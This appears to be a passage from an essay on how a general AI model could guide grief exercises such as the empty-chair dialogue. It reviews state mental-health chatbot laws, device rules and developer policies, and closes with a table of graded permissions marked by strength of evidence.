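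Nevada's ban on implied claims of professional care also affects how an assistant words an offer. A user needs to know that the exercise comes from therapy and may be painful, but "I'll take you through a therapist's treatment for grief" could suggest that the assistant provides such care. The assistant could instead say, "Some therapists use this exercise, and it may be painful. I'm not a therapist."

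These laws also limit what therapists can do with AI. In Illinois, a licensed professional may not let AI "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". Nevada bars mental health providers from using AI in direct care, though both states allow it for administrative work. A therapist who brought a griefbot into an empty-chair session, as Hatherley and colleagues imagine, would break the law in either state. A general assistant that ran a similar exercise unsupervised might be legal in Nevada. The laws protect patients from therapists who delegate too much, but here they could block the supervised exercise, which is more cautious, while allowing the unsupervised one.

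### Utah's permission and California's veto

Utah allows mental-health chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots whose conversations resemble those a person would have with a licensed therapist. For the law to apply, the supplier must also claim, or a reasonable person must believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. The supplier must then tell users that the chatbot is AI, and may not sell what they type or use it to target advertisements at them.

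Suppliers can file a policy with Utah's licensing division, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Mental Health Chatbot* page, and Moen reports that filing a safety policy gives them a legal defence. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* says that an earlier agreement between the state and a student mental-health chatbot helped shape Utah's law. Utah therefore comes closest to accommodating a regulated AI product, although its law doesn't require a clinical trial or a supervising therapist.

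Utah also exempts software that gives only scripted output, such as guided meditations. A recorded empty-chair exercise that keeps playing while the listener sobs would be exempt, but a chatbot that detected the user's distress and changed course might not be.

The California Legislature's *SB 903* would have prohibited anyone from offering psychotherapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducted it. The bill passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, for example in requiring a professional to approve routine screening results, and that he invited further work on the idea. He did sign AB 1979, which stops AI from independently performing functions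 reserved for licensed health professionals.

### Companion chatbots

California is also one of 12 states with a law on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. Each law requires the provider to disclose that the user is talking to AI, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

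Most of these laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant that remembers what the user said about their father last month might qualify. Five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, use wider wording that covers nearly any program that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Oregon will also require providers to use clinical expertise to decide what else to do for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

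Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that someone hurt by a breach of California's companion law can sue. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September. The law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, sue. Connecticut goes further and, with some exceptions, forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services. These laws don't settle whether an assistant may suggest an empty-chair exercise to an adult, but a company would be unwise to let it suggest one to a fifteen-year-old.

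### Medical-device rules

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Federal law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. When the FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not yet authorised any.

The European Union and the United Kingdom also start from the maker's intended purpose. Britain's medicines regulator also considers how much the software does, so a digital leaflet is unlikely to count as a medical device. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but the ban probably wouldn't cover a well-meant grief exercise. Hatherley and colleagues warn that Europe's split between data-protection and device rules could let developers delay or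 evade responsibility while regulators work out whose rules apply.

Medical device rules depend on a program's purpose, so they can treat two programs with the same wording differently. Grief is not a disease, but prolonged grief disorder (PGD) is a diagnosis, so a company that sells an empty-chair program as a treatment for PGD is probably selling a medical device. The same program may not be a medical device if the company says only that it helps people put unsaid things into words.

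| Rule | What it asks | A general assistant guiding an empty-chair dialogue | An app sold to treat PGD with one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Is the service meant to diagnose, treat or improve mental health? | Possibly therapy, unless the self-help exemption applies | Therapy |
| Nevada | Did the maker program the AI specifically to do a professional's work? | Probably not | Professional care |
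| Utah | Does it talk like a therapist, and would a reasonable person expect therapy or help with a condition? | Possibly, once the exercise begins | A mental-health chatbot, which is allowed with disclosure |
| California's companion law | Is it a companion chatbot? | No test for therapy, but crisis duties may apply | The same |
| US device law | Does the maker intend it to treat a condition? | Probably not | A medical device |
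| EU and UK device law | Does the maker intend a medical purpose? | Probably not | Probably a medical device |

A general assistant therefore faces the most legal risk in Illinois. Under most of the other rules, it might run the exercise without anyone classing it as therapy, but this results from how legislators and regulators drafted the rules, and we can infer very little from it about whether the exercise is safe.

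### Professional bodies and developers

Professional bodies mostly advise against using chatbots in place of therapists. The American Psychological Association did so in a November 2025 health advisory. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, written for the state's social workers, NASW's Nevada Chapter welcomes the Nevada law because it ensures that licensed professionals deliver care, and gives chatbots posing as therapists as an example of what it prohibits. These bodies have an interest in keeping the work for their members, but those members are also the people most likely to have seen an empty-chair session go wrong.

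Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 to set out how they should behave, allows them to give emotional support while caring that the person has other sources of it. It also rules out influencing people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, forbids using psychological manipulation to steer users and encourages support for their ties to other people.

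An instruction to picture the father can affect the user before they have thought about whether they want the exercise, which is close to what Anthropic's rule is meant to prevent. It still isn't manipulation in the usual sense, because the assistant hides nothing and is trying to help. An honest offer of the exercise fits both companies' rules better.

### When the user asks for the exercise

A user may write, "I read about the empty chair. Can you do it with me, about my dad?" They have consented to the exercise, though perhaps not to everything it involves. The assistant should still explain it and ask the same safety questions it would ask before offering it unasked. If the user had quarrelled with their father and had found his body, for example, the assistant could suggest writing a letter about the quarrel instead and explain why.

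Some users will refuse to answer the questions. They may find them intrusive, or they may be hiding what the questions are meant to detect. If the assistant then refuses to help at all, they will turn to the handout instead. A reasonable compromise is to offer only the letter-writing exercise, which the user can stop and reread, unless they are willing to say a little more.

CGT therapists wait six months as a rule of thumb because they are treating a disorder, so the rule may not fit this case. A man who wants to say goodbye to his father two days after the death isn't necessarily asking for treatment, and many mourning rituals would give him a chance to say it. The assistant can help him find the words without asking him to imagine his father's reply.

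If a user asks to relive the moment of the death, guiding them through it once would be closer to a debriefing than to complicated grief treatment. An assistant can explain how the treatment works and help the user look for a therapist who provides it.

### When the user already has a therapist

A therapist may have good reasons to hold off on suggesting an imagined conversation. In CGT it comes only after ten sessions of other work. An assistant that started one after the client's third session could bring up the hardest material before the client had practised setting a painful scene aside. The therapist might not hear about it for a week.

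The assistant could ask what the user and the therapist are working on. If the therapist has set an unsent letter as homework, the assistant can help the user start it. If the user wants to try something new, the assistant can help them write down the idea for the next appointment. An adult is still entitled to try the exercise without waiting. But if the user wants to keep it secret from the therapist, that is important, and it would be better for the assistant to ask about the secrecy before going further.

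### Conditions for each level of intensity

On this reasoning, a general assistant may start only the first level unasked, which is listening and asking about the dead person. It may offer a letter-writing exercise, and sometimes a spoken one, but should not start either until the user agrees. The table applies to adult users in places where the law allows the exercise.

Each entry in the last three columns is marked E, A or V. E means the entry rests on evidence about the same kind of activity, even if that evidence is weak or comes from people with other problems. A means it rests on an analogy with therapists' practice or with other treatments, and V means it is a value judgement. Few entries are marked E because hardly anyone has studied AI systems that guide grief exercises.

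| Level | Who started it | What is known of the user | Support at hand | What the assistant may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Talking about the dead person | User or assistant | Only what they have written (V) | None required (V) | Listen and ask questions, including what they would have wanted to say (E) |
| 2. Unsent letter | Assistant offers | They want help with something unsaid (A) | They can stop and return to it later (A) | Offer once, and wait for a yes (V) |
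| 2. Unsent letter | User asks | No sign of immediate danger (A) | They can stop and return to it later (A) | Ask questions that help them write, but leave the apology to them (A) |
| 3. Speaking to the dead person | Assistant, unasked | Nothing short of prior agreement is enough (V) | No support makes up for missing consent (V) | Not start it (V) |
| 3. Speaking to the dead person | Assistant offers | They have asked what might help; the death was at least six months ago; no suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe trauma (A) | Someone they could contact, and a plan for stopping (A) | Explain the risks, wait for a yes, then go slowly (V) |
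| 3. Speaking to the dead person | User asks | The same checks, but no fixed waiting time (V) | Someone they could contact, and a plan for stopping (A) | Guide it, or suggest a letter if an answer is worrying (A) |
| 4. Hearing the dead person's answer | Assistant, unasked or by offer | Not enough, whatever they have written (A) | Not enough without a clinician (A) | Neither start nor propose it (V) |
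| 4. Hearing the dead person's answer | User asks | The same checks, and they have managed level 3 without lasting distress (A) | Someone they could reach that night (A) | Suggest a letter first; if they still want to go on, guide them but leave the dead person's words to them (A) |
| 4. Reliving the death | User or assistant | A clinician's assessment (A) | A therapist who can repeat the exercise (E) | Explain the treatment and help them find a therapist, but not guide it (A) |
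| Any | User already in therapy | What the therapist has planned (A) | The therapist (A) | Help with homework the therapist has set, and suggest raising new ideas at the next session (V) |
| Any | User mentions suicidal thoughts | How immediate the danger is (A) | A crisis line, and a person who can be with them (A) | Leave the exercise aside and help them reach someone (V) |
| Any | Tested, supervised product | A clinician's assessment (A) | Staff who monitor the user and follow up (A) | Introduce exercises that the user agreed to on joining (V) |
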